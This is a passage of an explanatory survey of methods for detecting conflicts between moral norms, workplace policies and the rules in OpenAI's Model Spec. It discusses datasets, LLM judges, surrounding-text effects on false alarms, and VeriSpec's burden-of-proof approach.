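If these were rules without exceptions, the last norm would conflict with both of the others, since a waiter on shift falls under all three. They are compatible as defaults, because the last norm includes the condition of each of the others and adds one more, and by a common convention the more specific norm takes priority. If a program stored only the behaviour and the verdict, it would have two norms that allow drinking soda, one that forbids it, and no way to tell which takes priority.

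A program also couldn't infer the last norm from the other two. Given that workers may drink soda and waiters may drink soda, it would probably conclude that working waiters may too.

Specificity settles a conflict between two norms only when one norm's conditions are a special case of the other's. Suppose one norm allowed waiters to drink soda and another forbade it for anyone working. Neither would be a special case of the other, and both would apply to a waiter on shift, so they would conflict even with every condition stated.

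NormBank's labels are an imperfect guide to such conflicts because they mix what people should do with what they usually do. "Unexpected", for example, covers both forbidden behaviour and behaviour that is merely rare. Wearing a tuxedo to the supermarket is unexpected but not forbidden, so a norm that calls it unexpected doesn't contradict one that permits it.

The conditions are also less reliable than their tidy format makes them look. When other people checked a sample of situations, they judged that only 55% fitted their labels, and that the conditions could all hold at once in 82.5% of them. Ziems and colleagues attribute disagreements to differences in the annotators' experience. Even with the country recorded, one annotator marked honouring ancestors at Cambodian New Year as normal for Cambodians, while another, who did not know the custom, marked it as unexpected.

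### Generating contexts for 115,000 actions

Fixed slots make conditions easy for a program to compare, but some circumstances don't fit them. Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, used free text instead. Their dataset, δ-Rules-of-Thumb, contains about 115,000 actions from *Social Chemistry 101* and 578,000 added contexts, each meant to make an action more or less acceptable. Setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable in a field of dry grass. Each context comes with a reason, for example that a fire in dry grass is likely to burn out of control.

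Language models wrote the contexts, and most of the work went into discarding bad ones. GPT-3 first produced 212,000 contexts for 60,000 actions, but people judged only 56% of a sample valid. Rao and colleagues therefore trained a critic model to predict whether people would accept a context, and used it to cut the collection to 85,000. They trained a much smaller model on these contexts, used it to generate new ones, filtered those with the critic, and trained the model again on the ones that passed. After two rounds of this, they generated the final dataset and kept only contexts that the critic scored at 0.96 or higher.

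An NLI model removed repeated contexts by comparing those for the same action and dropping one of a pair if each entailed the other with a probability of at least 0.5. This is safer than NormSage's similarity cut-off, because a sentence and its negation should not entail each other.

People judged 85.9% of the contexts valid in a sample of 1,000. If that rate holds throughout, about 80,000 of the contexts are faulty. Rao and colleagues describe three kinds of error made by their final model:

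- Some contexts are irrelevant, such as being in a relationship while staying up all night.
- Some are far-fetched, such as a chess team made up of people convicted of serious crimes.
- Some push the wrong way. Asked to make offering people money less acceptable, the model specified that the recipient was in financial difficulty.

A context can be valid without reversing the verdict. In a separate test of the final model, people judged 71% of its contexts valid, and the published scores imply that about 41% changed the action's acceptability significantly and 30% only slightly. A slight change would rarely turn a prohibition into a permission, so many valid contexts would not explain why two norms have opposite verdicts.

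### How far context moves a model's choice

An LLM judge can use context only if its moral judgments respond to it. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) measured this response in 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each of the study's 302 dilemmas offers two actions, one of which breaks a moral rule such as "Do not kill" or "Do not deceive." In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

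GPT-4o rewrote each dilemma in up to three ways, and the researchers reviewed the results. The consequentialist version spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, here that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The emotional version describes the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve, such as the hostages' terrified screams. The relational version makes the hostages your own family. Each model answered every version 60 times, with different question formats and both orders of the two actions. The shift for a dilemma is

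*p*(break the rule | added context) − *p*(break the rule | original dilemma).

Most average shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. Models that rarely broke rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. The table gives the average shift for each rule, in percentage points. A dash marks combinations with fewer than five dilemmas, which Sauter and Schirmer did not test for significance.

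| Rule | Consequentialist | Emotional | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not kill | 10.1 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Do not cause pain | 6.4 | – | 4.4 |
| Do not disable | 13.9 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Do not deprive of freedom | 9.6 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| Do not deprive of pleasure | 13.4 | – | 15.7 |
| Do not deceive | 5.8 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do not cheat | 0.4 | – | – |
| Do not break your promises | 12.7 | – | – |
| Do not break the law | 10.5 | 7.3 | 4.5 |
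| Do your duty | 7.9 | 8.5 | 6.2 |

The rule against cheating showed little change, although 27 dilemmas tested it. Some of the larger figures are based on fewer dilemmas, including the 12.7 points for promises (12 dilemmas) and the 15.7 points for pleasure (14 dilemmas).

The direction of the shifts is unsurprising, since every added context favoured breaking the rule. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that the study had no control in which the added details were morally irrelevant, so some of the effect could come from lengthening the story. The models also chose between actions rather than deciding whether two norms conflict.

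The emotional versions still show a risk of using an LLM judge, which might accept an exception because the source describes it movingly. Screams make the hostages' situation more vivid, but they don't change whom the rule covers or when it applies. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, emotional details also moved people's choices by 10.5 points and family ties moved them by 12.2, compared with 8.3 for stated consequences.

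### From a flag to a rule and its exception

A detector might flag "You shouldn't cut in line" and "It's okay to go straight to the front of the line" as contradictory, because one forbids what the other permits. But if the second norm came from a story about a diabetic customer at a deli who urgently needed sugar, restoring that condition would give "It's okay to go straight to the front of the line if you urgently need sugar for a medical condition."

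The second norm now covers a small part of the first one's scope. A program can combine them as "You shouldn't cut in line, unless you have an urgent medical need." The original flag was a false alarm if the writer of the first norm would accept that exception.

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) used surveys to measure when American residents think someone may break a rule. Of 86 people, 88% said that the diabetic customer could order without waiting. Only 5% said that a traveller could skip to the front of a line because their flight left in three hours.

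The dataset has 148 stories about three rules (against cutting in line, interfering with someone's property and cannonballing into a pool). People tended to approve of breaking the rule in 58 of them, so the traveller's case was not unusual. They did not tend to approve in the other 90, so a condition in the source is not enough to dismiss a flag. About one person in eight did not approve of letting the diabetic customer go first. If one of them wrote the norm against cutting in line, it really does conflict with a norm that lets the customer go first.

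A judge may also receive the right condition and fail to use it. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested nine models on default rules about made-up objects, so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. When a new fact defeated a conclusion GPT-5.1 had accepted, the model gave the correct new answer only 3.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini recognised 95% of such facts as weakening the conclusion but answered correctly in only 20% of cases. Without reasoning before answering, Qwen3-32B was 67 points less accurate on defeating facts than on supporting ones, but reasoning reduced the gap to 1 point.

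These models had already answered when the new fact arrived, whereas Sauter and Schirmer included the context from the start, which may be why their models responded to it more readily. If so, a judge should receive each norm's conditions before giving its first verdict. Researchers have measured how restoring context affects false alarms for workplace policies, but apparently not for moral norms.

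### Explaining a conflict away

A judge that is free to imagine conditions can reconcile almost any two conflicting norms. Given "Do not sell drugs" and "It's fine to sell drugs," it could assume that the second norm is about licensed pharmacists and call the two compatible. If the writer of the second norm was defending street dealers, the judge has dismissed a real conflict.

Such conditions are easy to find. Workers for Rudinger and colleagues wrote almost five weakeners per norm. They were allowed to say that a norm could not be weakened or strengthened, but evidently they seldom needed to. Rao and colleagues suggest that an act such as genocide may have no justifying context, but their dataset covers everyday actions, and a model can nearly always produce a justifying context for those. Finding a context that reconciles two norms is therefore very weak evidence that their writers agree.

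Early models could also invent contexts without reliably distinguishing those that strengthened a norm from those that weakened it. Rudinger and colleagues sampled five strengtheners and five weakeners for each norm and checked whether any sentence appeared in both lists. At least one did for 98% of the norms with BART and 34% with GPT-2. Current models are far more capable, but a more plausible invented context can also be harder for a reviewer to reject.

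Researchers have begun to study reconciliation as a separate skill. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) asks models to explain how two contradictory statements could both hold, and scores the explanations with NLI judgments from LLM judges. Such explanations are useful when a conversation has left something out. But an NLI judgment can show only that the statements are compatible if we accept the explanation, not that the explanation is true or that either speaker had it in mind.

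One safeguard is to let the judge use only conditions it can quote from the norms' source passages. In the deli example, it could quote the mention of the customer's diabetes. For the two norms about drugs, it would need a passage that mentions pharmacists, and without one the pair would stay flagged. Some false alarms would remain, because writers often omit conditions that seem obvious to them. A person could still review those flags, but would not review a conflict that the judge had dismissed.

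## Workplace policies: what surrounding text does to false alarms

*CLASH*, the study of contradictions across policy documents, gives LLM judges the same pairs of clauses with and without the surrounding text. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, including that text cut false alarms from 29 to 5 on a local government's staff policies and from 29 to 6 on a university's. These results concern written policies, not moral norms.

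The researchers call two clauses contradictory if some situation falls under both and no single course of action satisfies both. A leave policy for faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff do not conflict, because no employee is subject to both. Taken literally, this definition excludes clashes between a prohibition and a permission, but the researchers include them in their tests anyway.

### Narrowing down 1.5 million pairs

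The local government's 100 policies contain 1,755 clauses, which form about 1.5 million pairs. The university collection consists of 43 regulations and policies from the University of South Florida. The system works in five steps:

1. GPT-5 mini, a small language model, writes a sentence stating what each clause does and whom it covers. It works from a summary of the document and the two clauses on either side. For "The supervisor shall approve all requests", the added sentence might explain that the requests are for vacation leave.
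2. The program turns each clause and its added sentence into an embedding, then finds the 50 clauses with the most similar embeddings.
3. GPT-5 mini invents a clause that would contradict the original. The program uses it to rerank the 50 clauses and keeps the top 25.
4. GPT-5 mini screens the remaining pairs and keeps any that might plausibly conflict.
5. A verifier, such as GPT-5.1, judges each surviving pair after reading five clauses on either side of both.

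The third step is there because a similarity search can rank restatements above contradictions. Suppose two clauses set a deadline of 10 days and a third sets it at 14. The third contradicts the other two, but all three have similar embeddings. Banerjee and Usbeck argue from cases like this that cosine similarity cannot express contradiction even in principle.

The invented clause adapts a technique from Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*. They had a language model write a made-up document in response to a query, then searched for real documents that resembled it. In *CLASH*, the score of a candidate clause *x* is

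score(*x*) = (1 − α) cos(*e*_c, *e*_x) + α cos(*e*_h, *e*_x),

where *e*_c, *e*_x and *e*_h are the embeddings of the original clause, the candidate and the invented clause. The researchers set α to 0.5, so the two similarities count equally. A restatement with similarities of 0.90 to the original and 0.70 to the invented clause would score 0.80. A contradictory clause with similarities of 0.82 and 0.88 would score 0.85 and move ahead of it.

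To test the search, the researchers planted conflicts in both collections and counted how often a clause's contradictory partner appeared among its top 20 matches. In the university's rules, adding the summary sentences raised this rate from 74% to 98%, a gain the paper lists among its main contributions. In the local government's policies, adding them raised the rate only from 80% to 81%, and reranking then brought it to 88%.

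Reranking left about 31,000 distinct pairs for the local government, or 2% of the total. The screen reduced these to 490, including 92 of the 100 planted conflicts. For the university, it kept 844 pairs, including all 50 planted conflicts. Most of the surviving pairs were harmless. The researchers intended this, because the verifier can reject harmless pairs but cannot recover a conflict that the screen has dropped.

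### Five clauses on each side

Policies often state a general rule in one sentence and its exception in the next, so a verifier that is given only the rule can raise a false alarm. The table compares four verifiers on the pairs that passed the screen.

| Collection | Verifier | Correct flags, clauses alone | Correct flags, with surrounding text | False alarms, clauses alone | False alarms, with surrounding text |
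|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local government | GPT-5.1 | 81 | 76 | 29 | 5 |
| Local government | Mistral Large | 77 | 71 | 48 | 19 |
| Local government | Llama-4-Maverick | 74 | 69 | 31 | 14 |
| Local government | Phi-4 | 92 | 65 | 214 | 9 |
| University | GPT-5.1 | 43 | 43 | 29 | 6 |
| University | Mistral Large | 40 | 40 | 37 | 11 |
| University | Llama-4-Maverick | 40 | 41 | 46 | 44 |
| University | Phi-4 | 50 | 32 | 506 | 13 |

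Surrounding text reduced false alarms in all eight comparisons, and not simply by making the verifiers more reluctant to flag anything. On the local government's policies, GPT-5.1 lost 6% of its correct flags and 83% of its false alarms, which raised its precision from 74% to 94%. On the university's rules, it lost no correct flags overall, and its precision rose from 60% to 88%.

The effect is clearest in Phi-4, the smallest of the four models. Without surrounding text, it confirmed every planted conflict and every harmless pair it was scored on, so it did not improve on the screen's results. With the text, it rejected nearly all the harmless pairs, but also more than a quarter of the planted conflicts that had reached it.

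Llama-4-Maverick's false alarms on the university's rules fell only from 46 to 44. The model seems to have needed more surrounding text. The published precision and recall imply about 66 false alarms with one clause on each side, more than with none, and about 15 with ten. On the local government's policies, however, the same model made 14 fewer correct flags with ten clauses than with one. The researchers chose five as a compromise, using the same collections on which they report their results.

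They also tried more elaborate ways of checking a pair, but none beat a single reading with the surrounding text. One design rechecked only the pairs on which the verifier had reported low confidence. Its F1 was .837 on the local government's policies and .672 on the university's, compared with .840 and .869 for the single reading. A verifier that could search the documents scored .690 and .731. The researchers suggest that the extra searches returned unrelated text, which the model then used to explain away real conflicts.

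Detailed instructions for each type of conflict helped small models that could barely do the task, but not GPT-5.1. On the university's rules, they didn't change GPT-5.1's recall and raised its false alarms from 6 to about 15.

### Comparison with an NLI model

The researchers also tested DeBERTa-v3-base, a pretrained NLI model. On the two policy collections, it replaced the verifier and judged the same screened pairs. The third collection is a set of 52 non-disclosure agreements. The task there was to find clauses that contradict any of 12 fixed statements, such as one allowing the recipient to keep some confidential information. Human annotators had labelled those contradictions for an earlier dataset. The table gives F1 scores.

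| Collection | DeBERTa | GPT-5.1, clauses alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local government | .611 | .771 | .840 |
| University | .469 | .705 | .869 |
| Non-disclosure agreements | .330 | – | .921 |

The full system used GPT-5.1 for the policies and Llama-4-Maverick for the agreements. The abstract gives .340 as the highest score for NLI and for prompting with whole documents, which does not match the .611 and .469 in the paper's results.

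The middle column suggests that the choice of model contributed more to the improvement than document context, which the abstract also credits. On the local government's policies, replacing DeBERTa with GPT-5.1 added 16 points without any surrounding text, and including that text added another 7. On the university's rules, the two steps added about 24 and 16 points. The paper doesn't compare results with and without surrounding text for the non-disclosure agreements. The gap there is also partly due to the search and screening, since DeBERTa had to compare every statement with every clause.

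DeBERTa's misses were concentrated in a few types of conflict. It found 39% of the cases in which a specific provision contradicts a general rule, and almost none of those involving deadlines or who has the final say. For example, "The director approves transfers" and "The department head approves transfers" contain no opposed words and conflict only if each official has sole authority.

Giving a language model a whole policy and asking it to find every internal contradiction worked even worse. Mistral Large and Llama-4-Maverick found over 90% of the planted contradictions, but fewer than 14% of their flags were correct. Their F1 was between .201 and .232, compared with .640 to .809 for the two-stage system on the same conflicts.

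### Rules for different groups of staff

The university has separate regulations for faculty and for other staff, often on the same subjects. Pairs with one rule from each set cannot be real conflicts, but they made up 15.4% of the 21,715 candidate pairs before screening and 19.8% of the 844 that survived it. The screen kept about 5.0% of these cross-group pairs and 3.7% of the others. A model that reads clauses without their surrounding text seems slightly more likely to flag cross-group pairs, perhaps because parallel rules cover the same subject with different numbers.

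After the verifier had read the surrounding text, almost none of its false alarms involved pairs of rules from different groups. The paper does not give the count or name the model. GPT-5.1 had only six false alarms on these rules, and a fifth of those would be about one, so "almost none" would mean little for GPT-5.1 alone. The claim is more impressive if it includes Llama-4-Maverick, which had 44 false alarms.

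The local government's collection of 100 documents includes 29 distractors, which use similar administrative language but are not core staff policies. Pairs involving a distractor made up 58% of the original candidates, 27% of those left after screening, and less than 9% of the confirmed flags.

Policies suit this kind of correction because a regulation normally states whom it covers, often in its title or opening lines, but the text around a moral norm may not. Someone who writes "You should always tip" on a forum rarely says which country they mean, and reading five more sentences might not reveal it.

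### Conflicts the researchers wrote

The researchers created the policy conflicts by picking an enforceable clause, writing another that contradicted it, and inserting the new clause into the same policy or a different one. Each conflict followed one of seven patterns, such as changing a number, moving a deadline or giving the final decision to another official. When the new clause went into a different policy, they rewrote it in that policy's vocabulary. The paper describes no independent check that the resulting pairs of clauses conflict.

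GPT-5.1 missed 24 planted conflicts in the local government's policies and 7 in the university's. The search and screening had already dropped 8 of these, and the verifier rejected the other 23, mostly on the grounds that the two clauses governed different situations. Showing the verifier more text may have caused these rejections, since context that reconciles two harmless clauses can also lead it to dismiss a real conflict.

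But some of the rejections may be right. A clause inserted into a policy on temporary staff arguably applies only to temporary staff, whatever its writer intended. The verifiers found 82% to 94% of the local government conflicts that were within a single policy, but only 55% to 59% of those between two policies, where a difference in scope is more plausible. Someone would have to relabel the rejected pairs to find out which explanation is correct.

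The scoring also leaves out many possible errors. If a flag does not match a planted conflict but one of its clauses closely resembles a clause from a planted pair, the researchers treat it as an "injection artifact" and do not count it as a false alarm. They reason that an inserted clause can be paired with the wrong partner. This rule excluded 184 of the 490 local government candidates and 288 of the 844 university candidates.

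Some of these pairs may be real conflicts, because a clause that contradicts one clause may also contradict another that repeats it. However, the researchers describe the wrong partner as an unrelated clause, and flagging two unrelated clauses as contradictory is a false alarm. The rule could also excuse a mistaken flag between two original clauses, since each planted pair contains an original clause.

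The paper does not report how many of the excluded pairs the verifiers confirmed. If GPT-5.1 wrongly confirmed them at the same rate as the other harmless local government pairs, it would have about 4 more false alarms and a precision of 89% instead of 94%. If it wrongly confirmed half of them, its precision would be 44%. The comparison between results with and without context is probably more reliable than the precision figure, because the same rule applied to both sets of results.

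Planted conflicts can also be artificially easy to recognise. Banerjee and Usbeck examined two tests in which GPT-4 had written both the contradictions and the paraphrases. They replaced the learned representation of each query with an average over all queries, so the trained part of their detector could no longer compare the two texts. The detector kept 79% of its advantage over plain similarity on one test and 95% on the other, because it had learned what GPT-4's contradictions look like. *CLASH* did not train its models on the planted clauses, so the models cannot have learned their style that way. But its reranking step invents clauses much as the researchers did, by reversing an existing rule, so the test may overstate how well the search works.

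### Conflicts already in the documents

Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026), in *Policy Central*, tested similar methods on police policies without planting any contradictions. Their 302 pairs come from one US department's documents, and 26 of them are conflicts, such as two sections that require annual refresher courses of different lengths. Language models supplied most of the labels and people checked only the disputed ones, so the labels are less reliable than an expert's.

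Finding the pairs was the main difficulty. For the 14 conflicts on which Baker and colleagues could measure the search, the conflicting partner appeared among the ten nearest matches only 57% of the time. They tried adding context sentences to the embedded text, searching with an invented partner passage, and reranking the results, but none of these improved the search. For example, one rule forbids narcotics officers from wearing uniform off duty and another requires uniform on extra-duty jobs, but neither was among the other's 20 nearest matches.

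This result does not refute the search results in *CLASH*, because fourteen conflicts is a small sample and the police system compares passages of up to about 600 tokens (roughly words or parts of words) instead of single sentences. Adding a sentence changes the embedding of a long passage much less than that of a single sentence. Still, this result is the more direct evidence about conflicts that nobody designed, and it probably understates the problem, because the benchmark contains only pairs that share some vocabulary.

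Baker and colleagues also built a slower system that doesn't use similarity search. A small model compares each section of one document with every requirement in another, and a larger model rechecks the pairs the small one flags. The system found 16 of the 26 conflicts, or 62%. They estimate that checking one document against the department's whole library would take about an hour and cost $40 to $80.

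Given the pairs in advance, the same system recognised 23 of the 26 conflicts, compared with 17 for an off-the-shelf DeBERTa model. But it also raised 34 false alarms, so its precision was 40%. Conflicts made up about 9% of the test pairs, and Baker and colleagues calculate that precision would fall to about 6% if conflicts were ten times rarer.

Access to more text did not reduce errors here. When the judge could choose to fetch surrounding passages, it corrected 24 verdicts but made 24 correct ones wrong. Some of these new errors were false alarms, in which irrelevant neighbouring text made two unrelated sections seem to conflict. The verifier in *CLASH* always received the same small window. Together, the two studies suggest that a fixed window works better than one the model chooses.

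Privacy policies provide another test without planted conflicts. Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find contradictions in the policies of ten popular apps. Two of the researchers checked the flagged contradictions by hand and counted borderline cases as false alarms. The models found substantially more contradictions than PolicyLint, an older tool whose five flags were all wrong.

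### Voting on the flags

The *CLASH* team also looked for real conflicts among the flags that matched no planted pair. Four language models voted on each flag, and the researchers checked the shortlisted ones against the source documents. They also ran the system on 27 volumes of US Department of Defense personnel policy, in which they had planted nothing. They report five existing conflicts, three at the university and two from an initial 30 candidates in the defence policies.

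For the local government, the vote rejected all 184 pairs it considered. The scoring also set aside 184 pairs as injection artifacts. The paper does not specify whether these are the same pairs, but if they are, any that a verifier had confirmed were probably false alarms.

Agreement between several models is weaker evidence than it appears, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine LLM judges from seven developers 1,000 general sentence pairs and compared their answers with the majority label from 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

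*n*_eff = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ],

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, four judges would be worth about 1.8. Choosing models from different developers barely helped, since their errors were almost as closely correlated as those of models from the same developer.

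The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimous verdicts were still much more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63% of the time. The sample deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so the error rates may be lower on clearer cases.

When all nine judges got a pair wrong, 51% of their errors were wrong answers of "contradiction", although contradiction was the correct label for only 16.5% of the sample. A vote is therefore least able to remove false contradictions, the mistakes it is supposed to catch, so the manual check is important.

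Of the five reported conflicts, the one about hiring looks the most convincing. One defence volume gives people on a re-employment list priority over military spouses, while another requires managers to select a military spouse who is among the best qualified. The university uses two names for the form for reporting discrimination, which is a real inconsistency, though a cautious employee could fill in both forms. In another reported conflict, one defence volume requires a rating of "Fully Successful" for a bonus and another requires "Achieved Expectations". Whether these conflict depends on whether both volumes cover the same employees.

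The other two university conflicts are doubtful. One regulation requires employees to be "in pay status" to receive any raise, but also promises that employees returning from unpaid leave will get the mandatory raises they missed. An employee who has returned is in pay status again, so the university can follow both rules by granting the raise then. Under University of South Florida guidance on raises required by state law, employees on unpaid leave likewise become eligible when they return to pay status.

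The last case concerns employees without permanent status. One regulation allows the university to dismiss them "without the right to grieve such action", but Regulation 10.213 lets them file a grievance if the university has misapplied a regulation. The University of South Florida's *Grievance Procedure* (2024) lets non-permanent employees complain about misapplied regulations in non-disciplinary matters but gives them no right to grieve termination. The termination rule is an exception to the right to complain, so this is probably a false alarm.

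An older version of the regulation suggests how a verifier could miss the exception. In the 2003 text, *6C4-10.213 Grievances*, the sentence that excludes termination comes six sentences after the one that allows grievances. If the version in the university's collection has a similar layout, a window of five clauses would have ended just before the exclusion.

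## The OpenAI Model Spec: five inconsistencies among 405 rules

The Model Spec is a document in which OpenAI publishes the rules it wants its AI models to follow. VeriSpec, the system described in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, searched it for rules that cannot both be followed. The researchers did not plant any conflicts in the text. VeriSpec reported 13, and the researchers judged 5 of them real.

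These results concern rules for a language model's behaviour, not moral norms, although a few deal with moral questions. They apply only to the Model Spec's August 18, 2026 version. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on October 29 that OpenAI had reorganised the document around five values, so some of the five conflicts may be gone.

### Turning the document into rules

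VeriSpec stores each rule as (*t*, *A*, *P*, *Q*), where *t* identifies the passage, *A* is the rule's authority level, *P* is the condition under which it applies and *Q* is the behaviour it requires. For one rule, *P* is that someone has asked the model to transform a text, and *Q* is that the model changes only what it was asked to change. *P* and *Q* stay in ordinary English because the researchers expect translation into formal logic to blur the differences between "may", "should" and "must".

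Each rule also comes with any definitions, exceptions, worked examples and advice on trade-offs that help interpret it. The worked examples are short prompts, usually with one response that follows the rule and one that breaks it.

A passage counts as a rule only if it prescribes or permits some behaviour, so "the assistant may refuse" qualifies but "the assistant may encounter errors" does not. A phrase that narrows a rule stays attached to it, while a clause that permits something otherwise restricted becomes a separate rule. Such an exception can seem to contradict the rule it modifies unless the context connects the two. OpenAI had already marked 279 passages with short codes. The researchers used Claude Code, a programming agent, to mark 126 more, for a total of 405 rules.

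These rules form 81,810 pairs. To avoid checking every pair, VeriSpec sorts the rules into 45 topics, such as output format or when to ask a clarifying question, and assigns 162 of them to more than one topic. It groups rules that share a topic and an authority level, then merges small groups with related ones. This produces 32 units of 5 to 26 rules, which a language model checks separately.

### Ranking by authority level

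Source ranking resolves a conflict by favouring the norm from the source with more authority or reliability. OpenAI uses such a ranking in the Model Spec and calls it the chain of command. The table lists the levels from an earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) and the number of rules VeriSpec extracted at each.

| Level | Rules | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 190 | Nobody |
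| System | 15 | OpenAI, through system messages |
| Developer | 5 | Developers who build on the model, explicitly |
| User | 87 | Developers and users, explicitly |
| Guideline | 108 | Developers and users, explicitly or by implication |

Instructions given during a conversation also have a level. If a developer tells the model to act as a maths tutor that gives only hints, and a pupil demands the full solution, the model should follow the developer's instruction. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

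VeriSpec never compares rules from different levels, because the chain of command already determines which one the model should follow. This excludes 54,221 pairs, or about two-thirds of the total.

The ranking determines which rule the model should follow, but the rules may still be badly written. Suppose a root rule forbade all advice on doses of medicine, while a user-level rule required the model to give the standard dose when asked. The root rule would take priority, so the user-level rule would never take effect. VeriSpec would not report the pair, though whoever wrote the user-level rule would presumably want to know.

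Changing the ranking can also settle conflicts without rewording any rule. Until September 2025, the top two levels had equal authority, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI then placed one above the other, which decided every conflict between them. By the rule counts in the table, 2,850 pairs have one rule from each of these levels. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October 2026 version moved the section on controlling side effects from root to user level. A new run of VeriSpec would therefore compare that section with a different set of rules.

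The ranking helps less when rules at the same level conflict. A later message overrides an earlier one from the same source, but two sections of a single document are equally recent. If two root rules conflict, OpenAI says the model should default to inaction. This works well for prohibitions, since a model that does nothing breaks neither. OpenAI describes the root rules as mostly prohibitive, which may be why none of the root-level conflicts that VeriSpec reported was confirmed when checked.

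At the two lowest levels, an instruction from the developer or user can settle a conflict between rules. Without one, the model has to judge what the overall purpose of the situation implies. Some of this reliance on judgment is deliberate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes lists of considerations for grey areas that are meant to guide a decision without dictating it. Mowshowitz likewise says the five values in the new version frequently conflict, and he treats trade-offs as unavoidable in such a document. Tension between two rules is therefore not necessarily a drafting error, so a detector needs a stricter test for contradiction than tension alone.

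### The burden of proof

In VeriSpec's definition, two rules are inconsistent if they have the same authority level and there is a feasible situation in which both apply but no response satisfies both, even after taking their context into account. For rules *r*_i and *r*_j with combined context *C*_ij, the condition is

∃*s*: *A*_i = *A*_j ∧ *P*_i(*s*, *C*_ij) ∧ *P*_j(*s*, *C*_ij) ∧ UNSAT(*Q*_i(*s*, *C*_ij), *Q*_j(*s*, *C*_ij)).

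Here ∃*s* means "there is a situation *s*", ∧ means "and", and UNSAT means that no action by the model could meet both requirements. The definition resembles the standard used for real conflicts between moral norms, but adds a condition on authority. A language model decides whether each part holds, so the check is not a formal proof.

To report a conflict, the model has to supply three things:

- a concrete situation, which the researchers call a witness, with an explanation of why both rules apply to it
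- an argument that no response could satisfy both rules
- an argument that the context does not resolve the conflict

The second requirement matters because a situation alone is weak evidence of a contradiction, as with the dilemmas that Wu and colleagues generated. In a dilemma about honesty and kindness, for instance, a tactful answer may satisfy both norms. Someone who has to argue that no response satisfies both is more likely to notice that answer.

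### From 221 reports to 13

The researchers compared VeriSpec with five simpler methods. Each method used the language model Claude Opus 5 and ran five times. The "burden of proof" column shows which methods required the evidence described above.

| What the model received | Burden of proof | Reported | Validated | Precision | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, as a coding agent | No | 9 | 0 | 0% | $27.66 |
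| Whole document, in one prompt | No | 16 | 0 | 0% | $4.92 |
| Original text, by section | Yes | 10 | 1 | 10% | $58.64 |
| Extracted rules, by section | Yes | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | $63.94 |
| Extracted rules, in the 32 units | No | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | $47.46 |
| Extracted rules, in the 32 units (VeriSpec) | Yes | 13 | 5 | 38.5% | $55.62 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the burden of proof. When the model was asked only to find inconsistencies, it reported 221, of which the researchers validated 3. With the burden of proof, it reported 13, of which they validated 5.

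Most of the invalid reports were wrong for one of four reasons: the document contained an explicit exception, a worked example showed how to handle the case, the chain of command resolved it, or a single response could satisfy both rules. For example, one method that read the whole document reported a conflict between the permission to transform a user's text and the rules against certain kinds of content, but the passage on transformation explicitly covers text that would otherwise be restricted.

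Adding the surrounding text sharply reduced false alarms on staff policies. On the Model Spec, the model had the relevant context both with and without the burden of proof, so missing text did not cause its false alarms. It apparently failed to use the context until it had to explain why the context did not resolve the conflict. Some of the improvement might also come from a clearer definition of an inconsistency, since the paper does not specify whether the simpler prompt included one.

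The stricter method surprisingly also found more validated conflicts, five rather than three, but that difference is too small to mean much. The fall in false alarms, from 218 to 8, is much stronger evidence. It also saves reviewers' time, which the running costs don't include. If checking a report took 15 minutes, each reviewer would need about 55 hours for the 221 reports and just over 3 hours for the stricter method's 13.

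Grouping the rules by topic helped too. Both section-based methods found only the conflict about legal omissions, whose two rules are in the same section. The coding agent and the single prompt had access to every rule but found no valid conflict.

### Could one response satisfy both rules?

Two reviewers examined each report independently and discussed the ones they disagreed on. The paper does not report how often they disagreed, or whether they knew which method had produced a report. The researchers did this validation themselves. They also sent the five conflicts to the developers of the Model Spec, who responded positively and began internal discussions. That response is encouraging but does not confirm that all five are defects.

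| Subject | Level | First rule | Second rule | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal omissions | System | Obey applicable local law | Tell users when legal requirements cause an omission | A law requires an omission and forbids mentioning it |
| Code | User | Change only what the user asked to change | Code meant to run should typically have no syntax errors | A user wants comments added to faulty code and only the code returned |
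| Translation | User | Transform text without comment if a program will use the output | Point out false premises in a request | A developer wants only a translation of a false sentence |
| Fiction | User | State clearly that fundamental human rights violations are wrong | Help with creative work without imposing an objective viewpoint | A user wants a fictional monologue in favour of legal slavery |
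| Reassurance | User | Politeness is allowed, to avoid worsening concerns about self-image | Do not flatter the user | A parent who has put a child at risk asks to be told "I'm not a bad mom" |

In the translation case, the sentence is "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", and a program will read the output. If both rules apply, it is hard to satisfy both. Adding a note about the error breaks the first rule, and translating without one breaks the second. Replacing Canberra with Wellington would alter the text without pointing out the mistake. Asking the developer a question instead of translating would also be a comment, and would leave the program without a translation.

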